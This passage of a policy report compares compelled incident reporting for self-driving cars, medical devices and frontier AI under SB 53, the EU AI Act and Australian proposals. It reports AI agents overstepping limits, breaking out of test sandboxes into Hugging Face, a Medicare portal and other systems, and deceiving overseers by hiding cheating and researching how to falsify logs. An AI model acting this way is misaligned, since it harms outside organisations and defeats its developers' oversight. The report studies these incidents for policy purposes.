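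The calculation needs reports that record the same facts in the same way. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found that voluntary reporting in American healthcare had missed incidents and produced data that nobody could compare. It recommends a standard form and a mix of compulsory, voluntary and public reporting. Even with a standard form, the person filling it in may not know which AI system was involved. In 170 of the 289 hacking cases, nobody had named the model.

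## What has compelled reporting shown about self-driving cars and medical devices?

The United States requires companies to report some AI failures in two fields, cars and medical devices. Since 2021, carmakers and their suppliers have had to report certain crashes in which software was driving or helping to drive. Makers of medical devices have had to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions since 1984, and more than a thousand devices now on the market use AI.

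### Driver-assistance crashes before 2021

A "Level 2" driver-assistance system both steers and controls speed, but a human must keep watching the road. Tesla's Autopilot is the best-known example. Automated driving systems, at Levels 3 to 5, do all the driving, at least in some conditions.

Before 2021, the public learned of Level 2 crashes mainly from journalists and from the NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents. The board studied a few crashes in depth, including fatal ones in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Mountain View, California, in 2018. In June 2021 Reuters reported that the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, had opened 30 investigations since 2016 into Tesla crashes in which it suspected driver assistance was in use.

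Voluntary sources added little. From 2020 NHTSA ran a programme in which companies could tell the public where they were testing automated vehicles, but it did not collect crash reports. Tesla has published its own crash rates since 2018, under its own counting rules. Senator Markey's office has objected that Tesla attributes a crash to its Full Self-Driving system only if the system was on at impact or in the five seconds before. NHTSA now uses 30 seconds, so a company must report a crash that happens ten seconds after the driver switches the system off, but Tesla would leave it out of its figures.

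A government that compels reports about a product may still learn nothing about the AI in it. Car manufacturers already had to report some crashes, but regulators could not use those reports to answer questions about automation. As NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains, the older early-warning rules covered only a limited set of deaths and injuries, and only when someone outside the company had alleged a defect. Manufacturers reported quarterly and did not have to identify vehicles with automated systems.

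### How the Standing General Order works

NHTSA issued its Standing General Order on 29 June 2021 under an existing statute that let it require any person to file reports "by general or special order". The agency served the order on 108 companies, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). They included carmakers, software developers and ride-hailing firms. Only companies that NHTSA has named and served must report, so drivers and car dealers do not have to.

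A company must report a crash on a public road if the crash was serious enough and the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect on 16 June 2025, sets the current thresholds. The table compares them with those in the previous version.

| Situation | Before 16 June 2025 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Report within 1 day | Report within 5 days |
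| An air bag deploys, but nothing in the row above applies | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing, but nothing in the rows above applies | 5 days | 5 days for automated driving; no report for Level 2 |
| Lesser crash of a vehicle in automated driving | Monthly report of every crash | Monthly report if damage is likely to exceed $1,000, or if the vehicle hit something or was the only one involved |
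| No crashes to report that month | A statement saying so | Nothing |
| Several companies know of the same crash | Each reports | One reports, unless another has different information |

A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The deadline runs from the day the company has "notice". NHTSA counts a news article, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit as notice, even if the company has not checked whether the claim is true. A company therefore cannot delay its report by investigating slowly. Under a similar rule for AI agents, OpenAI could not have waited to finish its review before reporting a breach.

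NHTSA had practical reasons for relaxing the one-day deadline. Companies had to keep staff available on weekends and holidays, while the agency often did not follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted the agency directly after a notable crash. A one-day deadline burdens companies with little benefit to the government if officials will not read the report for a week.

Two of the other changes may have done more harm than good. A company that had to state each month that it had no crashes could not hide one without making a false statement. Now it can send nothing, which could mean either that it had no crashes or that it failed to report them. Having several companies report the same crash also let NHTSA compare their accounts, although the agency found that the duplicates had little investigative value and sometimes caused confusion. Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department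 keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* (2025) welcomed the decision to keep the order but complained that the amendment dropped some reporting and did little about under-reporting.

### What the crash reports added

The first data, published in June 2022, covered about ten and a half months. Companies had filed 392 reports on 367 crashes involving Level 2 systems, according to Deseret News' *What the first large-scale study on self-driving car crashes reveals*. CBS News' *Hundreds of automated vehicle crashes reported last year, many involving Teslas* reported that Teslas accounted for 273 of the crashes. NHTSA had also received reports of 130 crashes involving vehicles with automated driving systems.

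The public had previously known of about 30 federal investigations of Tesla crashes in five years. Investigators choose which crashes to examine, so that number didn't show how many crashes had happened, but nobody outside the companies had a better one. However, in 294 of the 392 new reports, the company had not recorded how badly anyone was hurt. Six of the other 98 reports listed a death.

According to the NTSB, by December 2025 Tesla had reported 2,439 Level 2 incidents, about 85% of the total. That implies roughly 2,870 from all manufacturers in four and a half years. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA expects about 3,704 Level 2 reports a year and states that this is consistent with what it has received under the 2025 rules. Either reports have risen very quickly or the two agencies count them differently. NHTSA also expects about 5,425 reportable crashes a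 year from automated driving.

NHTSA credits the Level 2 crash reports with informing "numerous" investigations. The best-known one examined Tesla's Autopilot, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the system's checks on whether drivers were paying attention. NHTSA also had complaints, police records and its own crash investigations, so the reports may not have been essential to that recall. But they let officials look for patterns across hundreds of crashes without waiting for a complaint about each one.

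### Why the totals cannot rank companies

Companies do not have to tell NHTSA how many vehicles they have on the road or how far those vehicles travel. Suppose one company reports 200 crashes over 100 million miles and another reports 20 over 2 million. The second company has five times as many crashes per mile, even though it reports a tenth as many in total. For this reason, NHTSA warned against using the first release to compare carmakers, CBS News reported.

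Several organisations asked NHTSA to fix this in 2026, and it declined. The agency regards the order as an early warning of defects in particular vehicles, and it can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. It also refused to require reports of near-misses, because of the burden on companies. This is reasonable for an agency looking for defects, but it leaves the public unable to tell whether the technology is safe. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety instead compared the crash rates of vehicles that had Level 2 systems with those of similar vehicles that had only features such as automatic emergency braking. It found no lower crash rate with Level 2, according to the NTSB.

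Companies can also ask NHTSA to keep three items from the public as business secrets: the version of the automated system, whether it was operating in the conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Consumer Reports (2026) argues that details of a crash on a public road should rarely, if ever, be confidential. NHTSA still reads the full report, but the redactions prevent outsiders from checking whether the agency has missed something.

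### Crashes that the manufacturer never heard about

The order's largest weakness is that a manufacturer can report only the crashes it knows about. About 74% of all Level 2 reports came from telematics, the data that a car sends to its maker by radio, and Tesla's cars supplied 95% of those. Nine other carmakers had reported fewer than ten incidents each by December 2025. Yet more than half of the 2023 models from nine manufacturers whose cars make up most of the US fleet had Level 2 capability, so drivers of those models were presumably having crashes too. The NTSB concluded that companies probably under-report such crashes.

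Two fatal crashes in early 2024 show how a company can fail to notice crashes involving its own driving system. On 24 February a Ford with its hands-free system on hit a stationary car in San Antonio, Texas, killing one person. Ford learned of it nearly two weeks later from a post on an online forum that its staff monitored. On 3 March another Ford with the system on hit a stopped car in Philadelphia, killing two people. Ford learned of that crash a month later, when investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) called to ask about it. The investigators knew about the crash only because a police officer had contacted them for advice.

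Ford reported both crashes once it knew of them, as the order required. The Philadelphia car had automatically called the emergency services and sent Ford some crash data, but the data did not show whether the hands-free system was on. Ford also ran two programmes that collected information about how drivers used the system, but it had not designed either to detect crashes. Of the 35 reports Ford had filed by December 2025, at least 16 were based on information from drivers or their representatives, and the database lists telematics (data transmitted by the car) as the source of only two.

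Even Tesla's telematics misses many crashes. When NHTSA closed its Autopilot investigation in April 2024, it wrote that Tesla mostly received data on crashes in which an air bag or similar restraint had deployed, which happens in about 18% of police-reported crashes. A company with good monitoring can look more dangerous than one with poor monitoring because it reports more crashes, even if it still misses most of its minor ones.

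The proposed remedies would require companies to detect crashes as well as report them. The NTSB recommended that NHTSA require new cars with Level 2 systems to notify the manufacturer of any reportable crash. Consumer Reports would go further and make any company that is technically able to monitor its vehicles responsible for finding crashes. NHTSA kept its definition of notice unchanged in May 2026, but it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation and could revisit the definition then.

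### Tesla's late reports

In August 2025 NHTSA opened an inquiry into why Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. The rules at the time required companies to report within one or five days of receiving notice of a crash. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla sent many of the late reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis, and blamed the delays on a data collection problem that it said it had fixed.

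NHTSA could see the delay because each report gives the dates of the crash and the submission. Its letter to Tesla, *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), listed more than 120 reports, about 5% of all that Tesla had filed by the end of the year. For each one, NHTSA asked when Tesla first received notice of the crash and what every relevant employee had done to discover it. It also asked for a history of system outages since August 2021.

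These questions separate the detection lag from the notification lag. If a faulty component had stopped cars from sending data, Tesla may have had no notice for months and broken no deadline. If Tesla had received the data and nobody had looked at it, the company would have a weaker excuse for reporting late. Australia had no legal way to ask OpenAI the same questions about the four weeks before the company's email on the Medicare breach.

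NHTSA also wrote that it had received information about customers who claimed to have crashed with Autopilot or Full Self-Driving on, and that Tesla might never have reported these crashes. It told Tesla to list any such crashes. Officials can count late reports once they arrive, but to find missing ones NHTSA needed a second source, apparently someone who knew about the claims.

### Cruise and the missing twenty feet

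Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver there hit a woman crossing a street and knocked her into the path of an empty Cruise car. The car braked but ran her over before stopping. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over to the kerb, as it would after a minor crash, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries.

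The order gave Cruise one day to report. Its report to NHTSA described the collision but left out the dragging, which revealed a dangerous fault in the software. The update it filed ten days after the crash also left out the dragging. Anyone reading the two filings would have concluded that a human driver had caused the crash and that the Cruise car had done little wrong.

The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met with regulators on 3 October. Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting news stories that blamed their car for the original collision. In the meetings, staff tried to play the full video without commentary, but a poor internet connection seems to have kept some officials from seeing the end, and nobody from Cruise told them what they had missed.

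California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which issues permits for driverless cars, said the footage it first saw ended before the dragging. Cruise disputed this. The department learned from another government agency that the car had moved again, asked for the rest of the video and received it on 13 October. On 24 October it suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver. Cruise soon suspended its operations nationwide and recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. Its chief executive resigned in November.

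Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for its incomplete reports. It also paid a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. These sums were small for a company on which General Motors had spent billions. Losing its permits hurt Cruise far more, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

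Cruise left a decisive fact out of its crash report despite the reporting duty, but the duty made the omission an offence that prosecutors could prove from the company's own documents. If the report had been voluntary, Cruise could have said that it had never promised a full account, though lying to federal officials can be a crime even then. The omission came to light because two agencies were looking at the same crash and talked to each other. The car had also recorded the crash on video, which California could demand because Cruise needed the state's permission to operate. If an AI developer leaves a decisive fact out of a report, there may be no second agency with its own evidence to reveal the omission.

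### How device makers report

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, receives more than two million reports of device problems a year. It publishes them in a database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). Manufacturers must report within 30 days of learning that a device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury, and hospitals must do so within ten working days. Doctors, nurses and patients can report voluntarily.

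Medical device manufacturers must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury. This is a binding duty to report some near-misses, and Schwab and colleagues found no such duty in the rules on general-purpose AI that they surveyed. The duty is easier to enforce for devices than for AI agents because a faulty device usually leaves evidence outside the manufacturer's logs. When a customer complains, the manufacturer must keep the complaint on file, and FDA inspectors can read it.

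Compelled reporting brings in events without injuries. Lyell and colleagues (2023), in *More than algorithms*, analysed 266 reports to MAUDE about devices that use machine learning, from 2015 to October 2021. Of these, 16% described harm and 66% described hazards that could have caused it. In 82% of the events, the main contributor was a problem with the data going into the device, such as a poor image, rather than the algorithm. Mistakes in using the devices made up 7% of the events but were about four times as likely to cause harm as other problems.

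### Few devices, few details

Most AI devices have no reports in the database. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic and colleagues, 2025) examined 823 devices that the FDA had cleared between 2010 and 2023 and found 943 reports. Fewer than five devices accounted for more than 98% of the reports, which leaves about 19 at most for the more than 800 others. The products with the most reports included a blood-glucose meter and a laboratory system for identifying microbes.

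These two devices probably attract reports because their users can check the results. A diabetic who gets a strange glucose reading can prick another finger, and a laboratory can repeat a test. If the second result differs, the user has a reason to complain. MAUDE, like the crash data, also lacks usage figures, because manufacturers do not report how often people use each device. The number of reports therefore cannot establish that the glucose meter is hundreds of times more dangerous than software that reads chest scans.

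The reports often leave out information an investigator would need. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley et al., 2024) examined 429 reports about AI-enabled devices and judged that AI might have contributed to 108 of the events (25%). Another 148 reports (34%) contained too little information to tell. The reporting form had no field for whether AI was involved, so a cracked casing on an AI device and a wrong diagnosis by it can enter the database in the same way. Researchers had to start from the FDA's separate list of AI-enabled devices and use the written descriptions to work out whether AI had played a part.

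### Wrong answers that look like right ones

Suppose a hospital uses software to find tumours on scans. The software marks a scan as clear, the radiologist agrees, and the patient goes home. Eighteen months later another hospital finds a cancer. Its doctors may never see the first scan, and if they do, they may blame the radiologist or decide that the tumour was too small to see at the time. Nobody has a reason to think of the software, so nobody tells the manufacturer about the missed tumour, and its duty to report is never triggered.

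Even a doctor who suspects the software may not think it malfunctioned. If the FDA cleared it on evidence that it finds 90 tumours in 100, ten misses are expected. If the hospital then buys a new scanner whose images differ slightly, the software might start finding only 80. Twice as many patients would get a false all-clear, but each miss would look like the ones that were expected, so reports of individual events would not reveal the change. To find it, the hospital or the manufacturer would have to compare the software's answers with later diagnoses for many patients, and a duty to report individual events does not require them to do that.

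Reporting fails for different reasons in the two fields. The people in a car crash know it happened, but it can be hard to learn whether the software was driving. With a diagnostic device, everyone may know that the software was in use without realising that anything has gone wrong. Reporting duties have worked best where someone outside the company could see both the failure and the machine responsible, as with a glucose meter. Through these duties, NHTSA received reports of thousands of crashes that it could search for patterns, and the FDA learned of malfunctions that it could act on before anyone was hurt. But the reports did not cover the crashes that Ford had not noticed or the tumours that nobody knew the software had missed.

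## What have the first reporting laws for advanced AI models revealed?

California's reporting law for the most advanced AI models, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. In August a state official said the law had not required OpenAI to report the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI did report the break-in to the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether the EU's AI Act required it to. According to GovAI, the public learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, government testers, the developers themselves and the companies the agents had broken into.

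### The duties side by side

SB 53 gives frontier developers 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell the authorities within 24 hours. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use essentially the same definition of an incident but allow only 72 hours, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

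In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets specific deadlines for these reports.

| Rule | What developers must report | Deadline | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Critical safety incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | In force since January 2026 |
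| New York, RAISE Act | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Essentially the same | 72 hours | Takes effect at the start of 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Serious incidents | "Without undue delay" | In force since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, including serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 days for disrupted infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Voluntary |

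California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for a company worth hundreds of billions. But the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A report under the state laws can also be very short. Arnold and Llerena point out that these laws require little more than the date of the event and a brief summary. A developer could meet that standard without mentioning that its staff had seen earlier warnings.

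A developer could comply with SB 53, California's reporting law, without reporting to the state. The law allows the Office of Emergency Services to designate a federal law or guidance document as a substitute if its reporting standards are at least roughly as strict. Developers could then choose to follow the substitute, which does not have to require any report to California.

### Was the break-in a critical safety incident?

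SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or alters or steals them, and this results in "death or bodily injury".
- A catastrophic risk (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage) materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes "death or bodily injury".
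- A frontier model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The Hugging Face break-in does not fit any of the first three categories, because it injured nobody and caused far less than a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI had clearly lost control of its agents, but the third category covers loss of control only when someone is hurt.

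It is less clear whether the break-in falls into the fourth category, which has three conditions. Arnold and Llerena wrote in July that it might meet one or more of them, but they doubted that it met all three.

On deception, they noted that nobody outside OpenAI could yet tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. METR has since answered much of this question, finding that the agents wanted to disguise their cheating and had researched how to falsify their logs. OpenAI would now struggle to argue that its agents had not tried to deceive it.

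Under the second condition, the law excludes deceptive behaviour only when it occurs in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was instead testing how well its models could hack. Arnold and Llerena also read the exclusion narrowly. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads it as covering the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running, but that reading fits the wording less well.

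They considered the remaining condition, catastrophic risk, the hardest to satisfy. One argument for reporting is that SB 53 lists a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight among the ways a model might cause a catastrophe, and OpenAI's agents had just carried one out. But the attack did limited financial harm, and almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk of catastrophe a little, so a developer could honestly conclude that the increase in risk was not "material".

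A developer also has to reach that conclusion before it knows much. OpenAI found its own role on 20 July, so a 15-day deadline would have expired on 4 August, but METR didn't publish its evidence of deception until 26 August. Arnold and Llerena object that a reporting law is supposed to produce this kind of information, so it makes little sense to require it before a report is due.

The deadline would have mattered most for the earlier escapes. Some OpenAI staff knew by about 26 May that agents had reached the internet without permission. If SB 53 had clearly covered this, OpenAI would have had to tell California by about 10 June, a month before the agents got into Hugging Face.

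### What California has received

At a state legislature hearing on advanced AI and cybersecurity on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, said that the OpenAI incident "did not meet the threshold" (CalMatters' transcript, *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection*, 2026). He acknowledged that the summer's incidents had come to light through voluntary disclosure.

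The office has opened a secure portal where developers and the public can submit reports. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, asked whether it had received any. Snow replied that the state was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on the incidents, but he gave no number. Bauer-Kahan then went through the law's thresholds for a developer's size and for mass injury or damage. Neither mentioned deception, so their exchange did not explain why the fourth category had not applied.

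Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reports that Bauer-Kahan also said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53. The State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* lists an annual report on critical safety incidents, with the first due on 1 January 2027. The law requires the office to anonymise and aggregate the report's information. The first official count may help a little, but a count of zero would not show whether companies were complying.

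Companies may well have filed no reports under these laws. Fischer and Presta conclude that no AI agent's escape has clearly met the definition of a reportable incident so far. One of their examples is Google's Gemini, which hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Google told the public nearly two months later, when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

California has another source of information about unreleased models. Large developers must send the Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. Snow told the hearing that these would help the state identify patterns of risk. Officials have good reason to want the summaries, since an unreleased model did most of the damage at Hugging Face. But the developer does the assessment and writes the summary,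 so any danger it has overlooked will be missing from the summary.

The hearing produced information that SB 53 had not. Kyla Guru of Anthropic told legislators that the Hugging Face incident had led the company to review 141,000 of its own test logs. The company found three cases in which a test environment had mistakenly been connected to the internet and Anthropic's models had got into the systems of real organisations. This is fairly strong evidence that one company's disclosure prompted a rival to search its records. Her account also lets officials compare the number of incidents with the number of logs reviewed, which they can rarely do. Bauer-Kahan said the companies' voluntary accounts were probably more helpful than anything the state would receive under SB 53.

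California may learn more by other means. Mission Local reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack. He can subpoena documents. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to work on new safety rules, reviving parts of a bill he had vetoed two years earlier. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) notes that the agencies had until 16 November to recommend changes, including wider incident reporting. California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, so an ordinary bill passed in 2027 would not change the reporting duty until 2028.

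Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that California's decisions will matter elsewhere. New York and Illinois will soon have to interpret nearly the same definition, and a developer could cite California's view of the Hugging Face case as a reason not to report a similar case to either state.

### Two readings of "serious incident"

The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

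Fischer and Presta say it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report the break-in, because it arguably caused none of these harms. The closest is serious harm to property, but it is doubtful that copied code and stolen passwords count. By contrast, *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) treats the Hugging Face incident as reportable but warns that future incidents may not be.

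The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, and the code of practice sets a deadline for reporting them. Both support the view that OpenAI had to report. But the guidelines are not binding and the code is voluntary, so a court could decide that neither can add a fifth kind of harm to the Act's list.

There is also a dispute about whether the Act covers the test at all, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Some lawyers argue that this puts incidents during tests beyond the AI Office's reach, according to Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*. The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI was already selling, than for the unreleased model that worked alongside it. If it succeeded for the unreleased model, European officials would know least about the models that developers are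 still trying to understand. However, the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and the Commission could argue that a test meets that description once its agents are running commands on another company's servers.

OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office despite these doubts. This is only weak evidence that the duty works, because Hugging Face had already made the attack public. A better test is what OpenAI did about incidents that had drawn less attention.

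### The RubyGems case

RubyGems is a public registry where programmers download packages of code in the Ruby language. In September, independent security researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted it in May and had tried, among other things, to exploit a recently discovered security flaw. A Commission spokesperson then confirmed that the AI Office knew of the case and was in contact with OpenAI, but that the company had not filed a formal incident report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*.

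OpenAI, however, said its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm that they had tried to exploit any flaw. If that is right, there was probably no serious incident to report. Even if the researchers are right, a failed attempt would be a near-miss, which falls outside the Act's definition of a serious incident because that definition requires harm. OpenAI may therefore have complied with the law without telling the AI Office about an apparent attempt to attack software infrastructure that many companies rely on.

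OpenAI did not report its agents' takeover of the German wiki either. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting the duty narrowly and reporting only its most serious case. The Commission seems to have had a similar worry, because earlier in September it urged developers to take incident reporting seriously.

The timing may also have mattered. When the agents visited RubyGems in May, developers already had a duty to report serious incidents, but the AI Office could not yet fine them for failing to do so. That does not explain OpenAI's silence in September, because the AI Office could issue fines by then.

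### The AI Office's requests for information

Those powers took effect on 2 August 2026. On 24 August, the AI Office sent its first formal requests to providers of general-purpose models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The office also asked providers of the riskiest models about their duties under Article 55, which include incident reporting. Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers in the EU, describes the AI Office's earlier approach as very cooperative.

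Euronews reported in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that by mid-October OpenAI and Anthropic were under investigation over their agents' attacks on outside organisations. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office judged these insufficient and sent the companies requests for information, according to Constantin's summary of the Euronews report. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the requests covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. One question was whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot break out of.

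The August requests were titled "Simple request for information", so companies may have been able to refuse them. Under EU competition law, a company can leave a simple request unanswered without penalty, although the Commission can fine it for a misleading answer. The Commission must adopt a formal decision to compel a reply.

The AI Act does not make this distinction. Article 91 requires a provider to supply the information that the Commission requests, and Article 101 allows a fine if it doesn't, so as the Act is worded, a provider cannot lawfully refuse. A company's lawyers might argue that by choosing the softer title the Commission gave up the threat of a fine for not answering. That argument is untested, and relying on it would be a considerable risk for a developer that wants to keep selling its models in Europe.

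The public so far knows what the AI Office asked about, but not what the companies answered. The Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets and other sensitive material in the replies, so the details may emerge only if the Commission publishes a decision against one of the companies. The investigation could still be worthwhile because the AI Office has not agreed, as METR had, to leave out OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of its response.

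The AI Office has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and companies that build products on other developers' models. If an engineer had reported what happened at RubyGems through the whistleblower channel, the AI Office could have asked OpenAI specific questions without waiting for outside researchers to publish.

### Australia stops relying on goodwill

Australia had no comparable power when OpenAI's agent broke into the Medicare portal. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to the Australian parliament in October that they could decide for themselves whether to notify anyone of such a breach, and said they would welcome a law requiring them to. OpenAI has also apologised for its delay, and Fischer and Presta report that it admitted it should have shared preliminary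 findings instead of waiting to complete its internal investigation.

The government ordered a rapid review, which made 18 recommendations. On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, accepted all of them. Companies would have to report cyber incidents and misaligned behaviour. The planned regulator would oversee security controls throughout a model's development and use, and would evaluate models itself. Reuters reports that the government will also consider changing the criminal law to deal with serious misconduct.

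Existing criminal law may be hard to apply to these cases. Fischer and Presta explain that the main US computer-crime statute requires proof that someone intentionally gained access without authorisation. When an agent breaks in without being told to, prosecutors may be unable to find a person who intended it.

How much Australia learns will depend on which events parliament requires companies to report. The Medicare breach exposed no patient records and injured nobody, so if Australia copied California's definition, OpenAI would not have to report an identical breach. The term "misaligned behaviour" is much broader. It could cover the agent's failed attempt on another Australian agency the same day, but also a chatbot inventing a citation, and no regulator would want a separate report on every invented citation. Parliament will also have to decide whether companies must report events that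 take place entirely on computers in the United States, where the escapes that OpenAI's staff noticed in May began.

### How to widen the duties, and the case for keeping them narrow

Arnold and Llerena want reporting to depend on how much an event would teach the government or the public about AI risks. They would include unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. A loss of control or an act of deception would be enough to require a report, but reporting would no longer depend on establishing either one. They would also shift the emphasis from released models to the ones that developers use internally.

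GovAI likewise wants the duty to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use, which would end the argument about whether OpenAI's test was exempt. It also recommends more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it, which Hugging Face could have used to find out whose agents had attacked it. Under GovAI's proposals, developers would have to plan how to fix the failures they report, officials would check that they do so, and the lessons would be shared across the industry. EU law does not routinely require developers to share such lessons.

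California's officials have defended a narrower duty. A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every security breach at an AI company. Newsom's office told critics that the law was designed to be updated as threats change. Ro Khanna, one of the members of Congress who opposed the earlier California bill, still thinks the federal government is better placed to regulate AI.

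The volume of reports is a serious practical objection. OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of episodes of unexpected behaviour in September. If each one needed its own report within 15 days, a state emergency office could easily overlook the few that mattered, and engineers would spend time on forms instead of repairs.

Arnold and Llerena try to meet this objection by making most reports less work. A developer could send a simple notice at first and a fuller account once it had dealt with the incident. It could report less urgent events periodically, as anonymised totals. For instance, a company that found 5,000 minor episodes in three months could send one table showing the number of test runs reviewed and the number of episodes of each kind. It would then write individual reports only on the handful of cases in which agents had reached other people's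 computers. Officials would have less to read than if the company had to report every case separately, and they could compare one quarter's rate with the next.

A second objection is that a trigger based on how informative an event would be is too vague to enforce. A developer that withheld an embarrassing event could say it had seemed unremarkable at the time. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency write detailed rules and revise them as officials learn which events matter. Legislators could also choose a trigger that is easier to check, such as an agent gaining access to a system that its operator had not authorised it to use. That trigger would have covered the break-ins at Hugging Face and the Medicare portal without any debate about deception or catastrophe, but not the false police tip or the visa applications, which involved no break-in.

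OpenAI opposed the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, which would have required annual outside audits and a means of shutting models down. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, told Mission Local that he believes it would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Since the summer, however, OpenAI has joined calls for California to toughen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A company that has already disclosed its incidents may lose little from a wider reporting duty, and may gain if its rivals have to disclose theirs.

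Wider reporting duties will be of limited use to other governments if the agency that receives the reports doesn't share them. Arnold and Llerena criticise some state laws for restricting what officials may share from companies' assessments of their internal models. The AI Act is more flexible, because it lets the Commission and EU countries exchange confidential information with regulators in other countries that have signed confidentiality agreements with them. Australia could seek such an agreement before its own law is ready. It might then learn from the Commission what OpenAI and Anthropic had told the AI Office.

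## How much do voluntary and compelled reporting each miss?

Under-reporting is the share of events that never reach a reporting system. To measure it, researchers need a count of the same events from another source. AI has few such counts, but medicine has many, because hospitals keep notes on every patient whether or not anyone files an incident report. Two large American studies found that hospital staff reported between 1% and 14% of the harm that reviewers found. Hospitals did no better at reporting harm to their state when the law required it.

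### What doctors and nurses report voluntarily

*'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events in Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) reviewed the records of 795 patients at three large American hospitals in October 2004. Reviewers looked for "triggers", signs in the notes that something might have gone wrong, such as an antidote or an order to stop a drug. When they found one, they read further, and a physician decided whether the patient had been harmed. This method found 354 harmful events, compared with 35 found by an automated search of the codes hospitals assign to each stay and four found by the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems.

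The researchers had chosen hospitals with well-established safety programmes, so indifference is an unlikely explanation. Staff were also not saving their reports for the worst cases. None of the four reports concerned a death or an emergency that needed life-saving treatment, according to a breakdown by severity in American Medical News (2011).

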